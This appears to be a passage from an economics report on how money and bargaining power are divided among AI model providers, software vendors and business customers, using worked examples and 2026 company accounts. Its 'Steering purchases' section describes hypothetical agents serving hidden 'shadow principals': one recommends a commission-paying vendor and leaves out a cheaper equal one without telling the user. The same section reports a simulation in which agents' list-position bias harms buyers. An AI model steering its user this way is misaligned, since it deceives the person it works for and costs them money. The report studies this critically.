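For one more year with the old model, the firm would pay up to $136,000, and the provider would accept anything above $18,000. If they split the difference, the price is $77,000. Without the switching cost, the firm would pay at most $96,000 and the price would be $57,000. The $40,000 switching cost therefore raises the price by $20,000. In the earlier two-period example, the vendor collected the whole switching cost because it named a price that the customer could only accept or refuse. A small firm that buys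 from a public price list faces the same choice, while a large firm that negotiates its contract should pay only part of the switching cost to the vendor.

The provider's loss also depends on how busy its computers are. Anthropic typically contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) compares this to an airline that pays for its aircraft whether or not the seats are full. If the computers would otherwise stand idle, the provider loses the full $120,000 when the firm leaves, because it still has to pay for them. If they are full and another customer is waiting, it loses almost nothing. The same firm might therefore get a discount in a quarter with spare capacity and none during a shortage.

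### Dividing a task worth $100

Two parties can split the difference, but the refund needs a customer, a software vendor and a model provider. Suppose it is worth $100 and costs nothing to produce. If any one of the three withdraws, the whole $100 is lost, but they can't each receive $100.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is one way to divide the money. Each party's share is the average value it adds when the parties join one at a time, taken over every possible order. With one customer, one application and one model, there are six orders, and the $100 appears only when the last party joins. Each party joins last in two of the six orders, so each gets $33.3.

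Adding a second, interchangeable application makes four parties, who can join in 24 different orders. The customer gets the credit if the model and at least one application are already there. That happens in all six orders in which the customer joins last and in four of the six in which it joins third, so it gets 10/24 of the $100, or $41.7. The model provider is just as necessary, so it also gets $41.7. A vendor gets the credit only if it joins third, after the customer and the model but before its rival. That happens in two of the 24 orders, so each vendor gets $8.3 and the two together get $16.7.

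With two applications and two models, the customer and the four sellers can join in 120 different orders. The customer is credited with the gain in all 48 orders in which it joins fourth or last, and in the 16 of the 24 orders in which it joins third, after one application and one model. Its share of the $100 gain is therefore 64/120, or $53.3. The four sellers divide the rest equally, at $11.7 each, so the two applications together get $23.3, as do the two models.

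| Sellers | Customer | Application vendors | Model providers | Shares under price competition (customer, vendors, providers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One application, one model | $33.3 | $33.3 | $33.3 | Same as Shapley |
| Two applications, one model | $41.7 | $16.7 | $41.7 | $50, $0, $50 |
| One application, two models | $41.7 | $41.7 | $16.7 | $50, $50, $0 |
| Two applications, two models | $53.3 | $23.3 | $23.3 | $100, $0, $0 |

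The last column assumes that interchangeable sellers compete on price alone. If one vendor asks for $8.3, the other offers to do the work for $5 because it would otherwise earn nothing. They keep undercutting each other until the price reaches cost, and the customer and the remaining single seller split the $100. Shapley's method gives the vendors more because it includes orders in which one vendor joins before its rival. The method suits sellers with limited capacity or established customer relationships better than sellers that anyone can replace at once. Real markets fall between the two cases, since even companies that host the same open-weight model gain little revenue by cutting their prices.

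By either method, power moves to the layer that is harder to replace. Nadella's prediction that agents will take over the rules inside business applications corresponds to the second row, and Benioff's comparison of models to chips and routers to the third.

The same calculation can include switching costs. Suppose the refund is worth $100 with the payroll application the firm already uses, but only $60 with a rival's, because moving would cost $40. Both applications can provide the first $60 of value, but only the current one can provide the other $40. If the $60 is divided as in the second row and the $40 as in the first, the current vendor gets $5 + $13.3 = $18.3, the rival gets $5, and the customer and the model provider get $38.3 each.

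If an agent cuts switching costs to $10, the current vendor's share falls to $10.8. The customer, the model provider and the rival vendor each gain $2.5 of the $7.5 it loses, even if nobody changes application. With two interchangeable models, the vendor would lose $9, of which $3.5 would go to the customer and $2 to the two providers together. A firm that uses agents to put pressure on its software vendors therefore keeps more of the saving if it can also replace its model.

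### Two mark-ups on one task

The $100 was a fixed sum, but prices also determine how many tasks customers buy. Suppose the application and the model cost nothing to supply, and customers buy 90 − P tasks a day when the two together are priced at P dollars per task. A company that sold both would earn P × (90 − P) dollars a day. It would earn the most, $2,025, by charging $45 per task and selling 45 tasks.

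Now suppose the vendor and the provider set their prices separately. If the vendor charges $30, the provider earns p × (60 − p) at a price of p, which is highest when p is also $30. The same holds for the vendor, so both settle at $30 and the customer pays $60. They sell 30 tasks and earn $900 each. Both would earn more if each charged $22.50, but then either could gain by raising its own price, because the other would lose revenue from the drop in sales too. The French economist Cournot described this problem in 1838 with the example of copper and zinc, which brass makers have to buy together.

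The outcome is worse if the vendor buys the model and resells it inside its own product, as vendors with their own agents do. The provider charges the vendor $45, the vendor adds $22.50, and the customer pays $67.50. Economists call this double marginalisation, because the second seller adds its mark-up to a price that already includes the first seller's. In the table, the buyers' gain is what they were willing to pay minus what they paid.

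| Market | Total price | Tasks a day | Vendor's profit | Provider's profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company sells both | $45 | 45 | $2,025 for both together | — | $1,013 |
| Vendor and provider sell separately | $60 | 30 | $900 | $900 | $450 |
| Vendor resells the model | $67.50 | 22.5 | $506 | $1,013 | $253 |
| Vendors compete, one provider | $45 | 45 | $0 | $2,025 | $1,013 |
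| Both layers compete | $0 | 90 | $0 | $0 | $4,050 |

If agents turned applications into commodities while one model provider kept its market power, customers would pay $45 instead of $60, and the provider's profit would more than double. Customers can therefore gain from agents while market power moves to the model provider, so lower prices alone wouldn't show that market power had disappeared.

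Companies can avoid the double mark-up by merging or by changing the contract. The provider could supply the model to the vendor at cost, which is zero in this example, in return for a fixed annual fee. The vendor would then charge customers $45 a task, sell 45 tasks a day, and pay the provider part of its $2,025 daily revenue through the fee.

Combining a fixed fee with a usage price also suits a provider that sells to many different customers. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, find that a monopolist does best with a menu of such plans, with higher mark-ups for heavier users. The monopolist doesn't know how much each customer values accurate answers, so it makes the cheap plan worse to keep those who value them most from choosing it. Suppose half the customers value accuracy at 100 and half at 60. Unless the provider can charge everyone their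 full value, it designs the cheap plan as if its buyers valued accuracy at only 20, which is 60 minus the difference of 40. Customers with high values keep part of their gain, because the provider has to give them a reason not to choose the cheap plan.

### Usage fees and access fees

The fixed fee in the contract between the vendor and the provider did no harm because it didn't change the number of vendors. The model in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) allows the number of firms to change, and both kinds of fee reduce welfare.

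In one economic model, a country buys all its AI from a single foreign provider. In one sector, skilled and unskilled employees work together, and each extra worker adds less output than the one before. In the other, many firms sell slightly different products, and new firms enter until none makes a profit. Each firm in this second sector chooses whether to adopt AI, and those that do no longer need unskilled workers. For each unit it sells, an adopter pays for skilled labour and pays the provider a usage fee. It also pays the provider a fixed access fee and pays a domestic licence fee that goes back to households.

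The usage fee raises the cost of each unit, and firms pass this on with a constant percentage mark-up. The access fee reduces the number of firms the sector can support. Suppose customers spend $1 billion a year on the sector, firms need 20% of their sales to cover fixed fees, and each firm pays $2 million for its licence. The sector can support 100 firms. An access fee of $500,000 per firm reduces that to 80, so customers have 20 fewer products to choose from.

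The provider can't charge whatever it likes, because firms can go back to using workers. Athey and Scott Morton call the limit the adoption frontier. In their model, a firm adopts as long as

usage fee ≤ m × (F ÷ (F + φ))^(1/(σ−1)) − s

where m is the unit cost of a firm that still uses workers, F is the licence fee, φ is the access fee, s is the cost of skilled labour per unit with AI, and σ measures how readily customers switch between products. The table uses m = $10, s = $4, F = $2 million and σ = 5, and holds wages and customers' total spending fixed.

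| Access fee per firm | Highest usage fee per unit | Price of the product | Number of firms | Provider's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $6.00 | $12.50 | 100 | $480m |
| $0.5m | $5.46 | $11.82 | 80 | $502m |
| $2m | $4.41 | $10.51 | 50 | $519m |

Suppose the provider has charged only for usage, at $6, and a regulator caps that fee at $4.41. The provider can add an access fee of $2 million, and every firm will still adopt. The product becomes 16% cheaper, but the number of firms halves. In this simplified version, the two changes cancel out for customers, because every point on the frontier leaves them equally well off. The provider earns slightly more. If the regulator banned access fees instead, the provider could raise the usage fee to $6. In the full model, income and wages also change, but Athey and Scott Morton still find that capping one fee shifts the provider's rents to the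 other. They conclude that a regulator needs to control both.

Displaced workers also limit what the provider can charge. As more firms adopt AI, displaced workers' wages fall, so a firm that hires them instead of using AI becomes more competitive. If lower wages cut that firm's unit cost m from $10 to $9, the highest usage fee the provider can charge without an access fee falls from $6 to $5. A programme that found displaced workers better-paid jobs would therefore also let the provider charge more, which is a reason to combine such programmes with limits on fees.

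### The "double harm" to displaced workers

Athey and Scott Morton describe conditions in which displaced workers lose when AI arrives at a low price and lose again when its price rises. The second loss is contrary to the usual expectation that workers benefit when the machine that replaces them becomes more expensive, because firms then buy fewer machines.

Suppose an unskilled worker earns $100 a day before AI. Firms adopt it, and the worker moves to the other sector, where too many people are now looking for work, and earns $85. Prices have fallen by 5%, so the wage buys what $89 bought before. The provider then raises its fees to just below the level at which firms would go back to hiring workers. No firm rehires anyone, but prices rise to 2% above their original level. Even if the wage recovers to $86, it buys only what $84 bought before AI.

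The whole country can also lose. If AI lowers the cost of living by 5%, but fees paid abroad and lower wages reduce national income by 8%, people can buy about 3% less than before. With cheap AI, prices would fall further and less money would leave the country.

These results depend on assumptions that many countries only partly meet. The economic model has a single AI provider, but firms can choose among several closed models or run open-weight models that trail them by a few months. If an open-weight model lowered the unit cost to $7, including skilled labour, the monopolist's highest usage fee would fall from $6 to $3. The economic model also has profits leaving the country, which fits a country with no AI industry better than it fits the United States, although Athey and Scott Morton consider it a fair approximation wherever the profits reach only a few people.

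The assumption that AI replaces all unskilled labour in a firm is probably too strong. The best agents still fail almost half of the tasks in Zapier's test of office work, so firms need people to check them. A higher fee could lead a firm to keep more of those people, which would help some workers, as the usual view predicts. A higher fee also does less harm if the other sector can use the displaced workers productively, for example because the government spends more on health care and teaching. If that sector needs skilled and unskilled workers in fixed proportions, unskilled wages can even rise with the access fee.

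Athey and Scott Morton present their models as a research agenda and do not estimate them from data. They concede that profits may be the main reward for developing better AI, so limiting profits too much could slow progress. Their models leave out switching costs and software vendors, and a vendor with its own market power would add a second mark-up.

If adopting AI destroys skills that are expensive to rebuild, the alternative to buying it gets worse over time, for firms as well as countries. A firm that lays off nine of its ten support staff can threaten to return to human agents only while it could plausibly rehire them. The AI provider's bargaining power may therefore grow even if its model and rival models do not change.

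### What company accounts show in 2026

If model providers were capturing most of the gains, they should have high profit margins. Anthropic published the first largely audited accounts of a leading AI company in October 2026, in its prospectus for a public share offering. The quarterly figures below combine numbers from Strauss and O'Reilly; Tully (2026), *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*; and Dina (2026), *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*.

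| Anthropic in 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Computing costs as a share of revenue | About 70% | 48% | 58% |
| Operating result | −$1.7bn | +$0.97bn | −$0.57bn |

Anthropic's third-quarter loss includes a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations with shares. Without that charge, the company would have made a profit of about 8% of revenue. The loss also reflects $5 billion of short-term computing, which cost far more than computing under Anthropic's long-term contracts. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter and computing costs rose by about $4.3 billion, so suppliers of computing received roughly 80 cents of each extra dollar of revenue.

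Research and development took most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of the year, and serving customers took less than a third, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion, so it spent less than 19 cents of each dollar of revenue on running models for customers. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, puts the gross margin on running models for customers at 85%, as 许 reports in *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*. The refund example used the same margin, with $18,000 of costs on a $120,000 bill.

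An 85% margin suggests that Anthropic charges far more than the cost of each request, but most of the difference goes into developing the next model. Without any computing costs for research, its operating loss of about $0.7 billion in the first half would have been a profit of at least $3.7 billion, or 23% of revenue, about the same margin as Salesforce's. But Anthropic can't easily stop this spending, because its customers would soon move to providers with newer models. According to SemiAnalysis, about 80% of its third-quarter revenue came from models released since April.

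The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, cites revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, which therefore received more from OpenAI than OpenAI received from all its customers.

The next table compares these figures with those of companies in other layers. The Nvidia and Amazon Web Services margins come from the companies' annual accounts and are older, so they show only the rough order.

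| Layer | Company and period | Operating profit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, year to January 2025 | 62% |
| Cloud | Amazon Web Services, 2024 | 37% |
| Models | OpenAI, 2025 | −160% |
| Models | Anthropic, second and third quarters of 2026 | 8%, then −3% |
| Applications | Salesforce, quarter to October 2026 | 22.8% |
| Applications | ServiceNow, quarter to September 2026 | 9.5% |

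So far, suppliers of chips and computing have kept more of the money than model providers have. Adding computing to the Shapley calculation as a fourth necessary layer gives a similar pattern. With one customer, one application, one supplier of computing and two interchangeable models, the two model providers get $5 each and the other three get $30 each. Computing has several suppliers, but during a shortage a model provider may need all of them, so each can charge nearly as much as a sole supplier could.

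Anthropic's margins need careful comparison with those of other companies. Its adjusted operating margin was 10% in the first half, according to Tully, and 11% in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Adjusted figures leave out items such as pay in shares. Anthropic also reports gross revenue while some peers report net revenue, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company that keeps $20, revenue is $100 under gross accounting and $80 under net accounting. A profit of $8 is then 8% of gross revenue or 10% of net revenue.

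The cloud companies' share is unknown. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Strauss and O'Reilly criticise the prospectus for not disclosing what Anthropic pays each of them. These companies also sell computing to Anthropic, so they can earn money twice from the same refund.

Anthropic's contracts also put it in a weaker position than its customers. Kahn (2026) observes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company has to pay for most of the capacity it has reserved, while its customers can leave at any time. Tully counts $630 billion of such commitments, 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel. These fixed costs would increase its losses if many customers left at once. However, its long-term contracts protect it from high short-term prices like those it paid in the third quarter.

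Customers have not used this advantage much. According to SemiAnalysis, customers spent about $9 with Anthropic in the third quarter for every $1 the same customers had spent a year earlier, yet the Fortune 500 companies among them spent on average less than 0.1% of their total costs on Anthropic. For a company with annual costs of $20 billion, that is at most $20 million, so a 20% discount would save it at most $4 million. If its spending grew ninefold again, the same discount would save it up to $36 million, and it would have a much stronger reason to prepare a second provider and bargain.

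## Model providers as intermediaries and as rivals of their customers

A model provider can profit from dependent customers without raising its price. Its agents can pool many customers' orders to get discounts from sellers, or steer customers towards sellers that pay the provider. The provider can also launch products that compete with its customers' own, or stop supplying a customer that has become a rival.

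### Buying for many users at once

Agranat and Gal consider an agent that shops for a large number of people. Each person sets their own preferences, but the agent decides where they all buy, so it can threaten a shop with the loss of all their business. When the shop offers better terms, the agent attracts more users and its threat grows. In their example, an agent represents 25% of the buyers at the American retailer Target, which may give in to avoid losing a large part of its sales. The agent can also combine buyers of different products. If it acts for 20% of flashlight buyers, 15% of tomato buyers and 10% of mug buyers, it can bargain over all three with a retailer that sells them all.

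A large agent does not automatically get a bigger discount per item than a small one. Suppose a shop sells a million flashlights a year at $10 and buys them at $7. If an agent leaves, the shop loses $3 on each flashlight the agent would have bought, whether the agent acts for 1% of buyers or 25%. But suppose the shop's supplier charges $7.40 per flashlight on orders below 800,000. Losing the large agent would then cost the shop $750,000 in margin and add $300,000 to the cost of the remaining 750,000 flashlights, or $4.20 in total for each flashlight the agent would have bought. If the shop and each agent split the difference, the large agent gets $2.10 off and the small one $1.50. The extra 60 cents draws new users to the large agent.

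The loop breaks if the shop offers every agent the same discount, or if users keep two agents and give each order to the one with the better price. It also slows down if the provider keeps the discount for itself, because new users then have no reason to prefer the largest agent. Agranat and Gal worry that dominant agents will keep the gains. They suggest using technical or legal means to stop any single agent from pooling too many purchases, but accept that this would be hard to enforce. The code that pools orders may be difficult to separate from the code that makes the agent useful.

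Pooled buying could help firms negotiate with their software vendors. An agent that negotiated payroll software renewals for thousands of firms could demand a discount that no 1,000-person firm would get alone. The vendor would lose bargaining power, and the model provider would gain some over both the vendor and the firms.

The Target case is hypothetical. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) notes that ChatGPT's shopping features are available to more than 700 million people a week. But an agent that only recommends products cannot withhold anyone's order, so the number of people who let an agent choose the shop matters much more than that figure.

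### Steering purchases

An agent may also serve the interests of developers, platforms or advertisers without its user's knowledge. Stocker and Lehr (2025) call these parties "shadow principals" in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*. Suppose the 1,000-person firm asks its agent to recommend a new payroll vendor, and one vendor pays the provider a commission. The agent might recommend that vendor at $96,000 a year and leave out an equally good one at $84,000. The recommendation would look sensible, so the firm would have no reason to search further. Stocker and Lehr expect companies to redirect advertising money to AI developers as agents replace human visitors to websites, which would make such deals more tempting.

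Affonso simulated a market in which buyers lose out even though nobody agrees to mislead them. A marketplace ranks six products, the sellers write the descriptions and bid for better positions, and an AI agent chooses one product for the buyer. The marketplace earns money only from the winning seller's bid. Over 20,000 rounds, the marketplace and the sellers each learn by trial and error what raises their own profit. Affonso ran the simulation 100 times and measured the buyer's benefit as the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

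| Who adapts | Buyer's benefit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the marketplace ranks by quality | 0.303 | — |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Marketplace only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Marketplace and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

Buyers do slightly better when only the sellers adapt. Better sellers earn more on each sale, so they can spend more on polishing their descriptions, and the ranking still favours quality. When the marketplace and the sellers both adapt, buyers lose more than twice the 17.4% they would lose if the two separate effects added up. Affonso calls this vertical tacit collusion, "vertical" because the marketplace and the sellers are at different levels of the market and "tacit" because they never communicate.

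The harm depends on the agent's tendency to favour products near the top of a list. Affonso modelled the agent's choices with a formula that imitates biases measured in language models, rather than using a language model itself. In that formula, the best product scores only 0.054 points more than the worst on quality and price, while first place is worth 1.30 points. Leaving aside badges and descriptions, the agent picks the worst product when it is listed first about 3.5 times as often as the best product when it is listed fourth. When Affonso removed the agent's biases, the extra harm from the two sides adapting together fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7.

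The effect of sellers' tactics on buyers also depends on the ranking rule. With a fixed rule, the tactics still helped buyers when bids determined up to two thirds of the ranking, but cut the buyer's benefit by 69% when bids determined all of it.

Affonso's evidence about real agents comes from laboratory tests, not public purchases. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 picked a product from the top half of the list 77% of the time. In another, agents strongly favoured whichever seller replied first, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. These tests used models that providers have since replaced. The simulated buyers also can't leave, so the marketplace loses nothing by giving them bad products, whereas a real provider could lose subscribers who noticed.

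A model provider whose own service ranks the products is in the marketplace's position. It is also responsible for the agent's biases, and it has less reason to fix them if it earns money from placement. A firm can partly protect itself by giving its agent the same offers several times in different orders and checking whether the answer changes. Position bias alone produced about four fifths of the harm in the simulation. Shuffling does not help if the provider leaves a vendor off the list, so for a large purchase the firm should compile the list itself.

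### Entering customers' markets

Many of Anthropic's customers build applications on its models, and Anthropic increasingly sells applications too. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) summarises a report in which The Information counted 13 industry-specific Anthropic tools by June 2026. The first was Claude Code in February 2025, and the latest included agents for financial services, Claude for Legal and Claude for Small Business in May 2026. According to the report, Anthropic used to warn customers before launching a product that might compete with theirs, but it no longer always does.

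A model provider has a cost advantage over a customer that resells its model. Suppose a start-up sells a contract-review tool for $60 a month per lawyer and pays Anthropic $40 of that for tokens. If running the model costs Anthropic 15% of what it charges for tokens, as SemiAnalysis's margin estimate implies, Anthropic earns $34 a month from each of the start-up's users. Ignoring sales and support costs, it would earn the same by selling its own tool at $40. If the start-up matched that price, it would have nothing left to pay its staff.

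If the start-up sends half its requests to a cheap open-weight model, Anthropic earns only $17 per user from the start-up, so its own tool is the better business at any price above $23. A customer that reduces its dependence on a provider therefore gives that provider more reason to compete with it. Lawyers would benefit from the lower price, as buyers did in the earlier example when one company sold both the application and the model, but they might pay more later if the start-ups closed.

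PYMNTS reports that some companies that build AI tools are responding by saying their products fit their industry's way of working better than Anthropic's do, or meet its requirements for monitoring AI systems. Others give their customers a choice of models, which Anthropic has little reason to offer.

Providers might also learn from their customers which products are worth building. *Сатья Наделла зробив неочікуване попередження компаніям, що використовують штучний інтелект* (Сизов, 2026) reports on a July blog post in which Nadella argued that companies pay for AI twice, once with money and once with their knowledge. When employees correct a model's mistakes, their corrections contain know-how that a competitor could not buy. Nadella objected that model makers reserve the right to learn from such data. The contract determines whether a provider may do so with a particular firm's data, so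 the firm should check it before its staff start correcting the refund agent.

### Refusing to supply a rival

In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced direct access to two Claude models for Windsurf, a start-up that makes an AI coding tool. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that the main reason was news that OpenAI was buying the company. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd" for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Nobody had confirmed the purchase, and Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) points out that Windsurf was still independent as far as the public knew. A customer can therefore lose access to a model because a rival of the provider might buy it.

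The largest case so far involves Cursor, whose coding tool competes with OpenAI's Codex. SpaceX, which owns the maker of the Grok models, bought Cursor in August 2026 for $60 billion in shares. On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the end date. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI says it made the decision because it was not confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, given that Elon Musk's companies had violated contracts before. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also refused to supply Cursor with its next model, Astra.

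OpenAI may be sincere about its reason, but it also has a commercial interest in weakening a company that now sells both a rival coding tool and a rival model. The damage should be limited. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the most its contract allowed, and in VentureBeat's survey only about a third of the firms that had replaced a model needed more than a month of extra engineering. Constantin adds that Cursor had already released Grok 4.5 on every plan in July, with SpaceX's AI division. Developers who chose Cursor for its access to OpenAI's models would lose the most.

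Anthropic has also limited what customers may do with a model they can still buy. When it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it disclosed in a 319-page safety document that the model would silently pass some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. Anthropic kept the limit but, after complaints from researchers, apologised and said that users would see each switch, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users when their request is downgraded*.

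Anthropic gave several reasons for the limit. The commercial one is that its terms forbid customers to build competing AI systems with Claude, a restriction it calls standard in the industry. It also said it didn't want to help foreign adversaries catch up in chips and the software that runs them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes another reason from the safety document, that recent models can speed up their own development. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, replied that if the aim were to slow this down, the company with the best model should stop using it for such work itself and let everyone else have access.

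The limit covers work such as training pipelines and chip design, so it would not affect the refund agent, but it does affect whether entrants can use the leaders' models to catch up with them. Nadella has criticised a related rule, which stops customers from training cheaper models on a provider's output, on the grounds that providers train their own models on public internet data.

Firms like the one with the refund agent do not sell AI, so they are unlikely to lose access to a model for commercial reasons, but their software vendors might. A firm whose ticketing vendor supplies its support agent should ask which models the agent runs on and whether the vendor has tested another model.

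### Who will own the agent

Whoever owns the harness largely controls the agent. Model providers, owners of office software, application vendors and customers are all trying to own the harness.

The evidence of demand is strongest for model providers, especially for their coding agents. In VentureBeat's August survey, which had a small sample, 69% of companies that installed OpenAI's agent platform made it their main one. Salesforce's decision to let salespeople work inside ChatGPT also suggests that a large vendor would rather share the user interface with a model provider than lose the customer.

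Owners of operating systems and office suites can put an agent in front of people who already use their products. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar's *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) adds that these companies can learn from their users' work and buy or obstruct smaller rivals. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of a small number of AI systems* describes how Microsoft, whose own models trail the leaders, offers AI in bundles tied to Office. The disputed survey of SAP customers suggested that Copilot is already widely used, but people may use a bundled agent without paying much for it. Javaid Sofi, in ProMarket, cites an estimate that Copilot earns $2 billion to $4 billion a year, less than Anthropic earned in the first quarter of 2026.

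Application vendors control the records and permissions that agents need, and they can charge outside agents for access. So far this has not given them a large share of agent sales. Agentforce is still a small part of Salesforce's business, and one survey found little use of SAP's Joule. Their position is stronger for agents that work within one application, such as an agent that corrects payroll entries.

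#### The customer's own harness

In a June essay, *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable*, Nadella (2026) argued that companies should own this layer themselves. He uses "human capital" for what a company's people know and "token capital" for the AI capability it builds and owns. The two should improve each other in a "learning loop". Staff use the system and correct it. The company runs private tests to see whether a new model does better on results it cares about, and it trains models on records of its own work. He considers a company in control if it can replace a general-purpose model without losing the "company veteran" expertise it has built up. The firm with the refund agent would pass this test if a new model could use its old complaints, its managers' corrections and their reasons from the first day.

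Nadella warned that a few models could otherwise capture the returns of entire industries, much as outsourcing hollowed out industrial regions. His advice suits Microsoft's cloud business. Sofi accepts it but points out that it can replace one dependence with another. Microsoft's Foundry service offers more than 11,000 models from many suppliers, but the tools and billing around them stay on Azure. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 63% of the cloud market. A company that builds its learning loop from one cloud's tools may have to rebuild much of it to leave. Sofi therefore wants customers to be able to move the whole system, not only the model.

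Messer (2026), in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, makes a similar case while promoting his own ventures. He compares providers' tools to PL/SQL, a language that Oracle added to its databases. Standard database code ran on any vendor's product, but decades of business rules written in PL/SQL did not, so leaving Oracle meant rewriting them. A firm that writes its agents' instructions and permissions in one provider's format could have the same problem, although providers now offer import tools that make conversion easier.

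Messer also reports that the share of companies running at least three model families rose from 68% to 81%. Many companies therefore have a reason to want a harness that works with any model, but they may not own one, because a company can use three model families through three providers' harnesses.

The cost of maintaining its own harness is a serious obstacle for a small firm. In the earlier bargaining example, a $40,000 switching cost raised the price of the refund agent's model by $20,000 a year. If the firm's own harness cut that switching cost in half, the price would fall by $10,000 a year. An engineer who spent half their time maintaining the harness would cost $104,000 a year, so the firm would need eleven agents of this size to break even on price alone. Free open-source harnesses reduce the work, and better results might justify the remaining cost. Large companies with many agents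 are therefore the most likely to own their harness, while small firms will probably rent one.

### Closed marketplaces or an open web

Whoever owns an agent will also influence which other agents it can deal with. In a closed marketplace, the company that supplies an assistant decides which businesses' agents it may contact, as Apple decides which applications appear in its App Store. The company can keep out fraudsters, rank sellers and compensate users for mistakes, but it can also charge for entry and favour its partners. In an open web of agents, any assistant could deal with any business's agent, much as any browser can open any website. That requires common standards for finding agents, checking who they represent and settling disputes.

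MCP and A2A supply some of these standards, but they do not require anyone to respond to requests. Slack and Amazon have shown that companies can use common technology and still choose whom to admit. An open web would also need search services to find sellers, and those services could charge for a high ranking.

Kapoor and colleagues expect closed systems by default and propose "agent advocates" instead. These act only for their user and run on the user's computer or in an encrypted private cloud, so that no platform can watch or redirect them. An agent advocate could compare offers across shops, combine several messaging services and leave a shop that treated the user badly. Kapoor and colleagues ask for public funding of computing power and AI models, open technical standards and rules that stop platforms from blocking these agents. They also suggest credentials that link each agent to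 someone responsible for it, and clearing houses that protect transactions between agents from fraud.

Kapoor and colleagues discuss several objections to agent advocates. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent stays loyal to its user. A company that starts by building agent advocates may later find it more profitable to sell influence over them. Earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed, and hundreds of millions of people choose chatbots from large platforms although alternatives exist. Kapoor and colleagues reply that agents have an advantage over earlier challengers because agents can work with the existing platforms' services, so they don't need to persuade everyone to move at once.

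The technical obstacles have shrunk since that proposal because capable open-weight models and harnesses are now available. Paying for an independent agent is the harder problem. A large company can pay its own engineers to build one, and Stocker and Lehr expect users with skills, data and money to be the best protected from shadow principals. Most consumers will use whichever agent comes with their phone, office software or chatbot subscription, unless someone sells them a better one and earns money from it only through what they pay.

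## What happens when a shared model provider fails or withdraws

A firm that rents its agent shares the underlying model with the provider's other customers. If the model stops working, all their agents stop at once, and none of the customers can repair it. The harm depends mostly on how long the interruption lasts compared with the time a firm needs to move its agent to another model.

### How supply stopped in 2025 and 2026

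| Kind of interruption | Case | Who lost what | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical outage | Claude, Grok and ChatGPT, 3 September 2026 | Many users of all three | From 34 minutes (ChatGPT's first fault) to 3 hours 37 minutes (Grok) |
| Retirement of a model | GPT-4.5 in OpenAI's API, July 2025 | Developers who had built on it | For good, after three months' notice |
| Silent change in behaviour | Claude, August and September 2025 | Up to 16% of one model's requests in the worst hour | About six weeks |
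| Security breach | Drift, a sales chatbot, August 2025 | More than 700 organisations potentially exposed | About ten days of theft, then a shutdown |
| Price or capacity limit | Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | Subscribers, who could spend only half their weekly allowance on it | One week, then extra charges |
| Government order | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | All users worldwide | 18 days |
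| Provider's own decision | Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies, September 2025 | Their subsidiaries in any country | Indefinite |

OpenAI's decision to stop supplying Cursor also belongs in the last row. Retirement is the easiest interruption to plan for. Three months is long enough for most firms to change models, since most of those in VentureBeat's survey finished within a month.

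A silent change is harder to handle because the firm may not notice it. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse. One of them sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a different version, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting. If the firm using Claude had rerun 300 old complaints in the first weeks, only two or three would have reached the wrong servers, too few to stand out from ordinary mistakes.

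A breach can spread through connected software, as it did with the chatbot Drift. Attackers stole the login tokens that let Drift read its customers' Salesforce records and used the tokens to copy data. Salesforce disabled the connection, and Drift's owner, Salesloft, later took the chatbot offline, so customers also lost the service. Drift isn't a model provider, but an agent with access to payroll, tickets and contracts would hold more valuable tokens.

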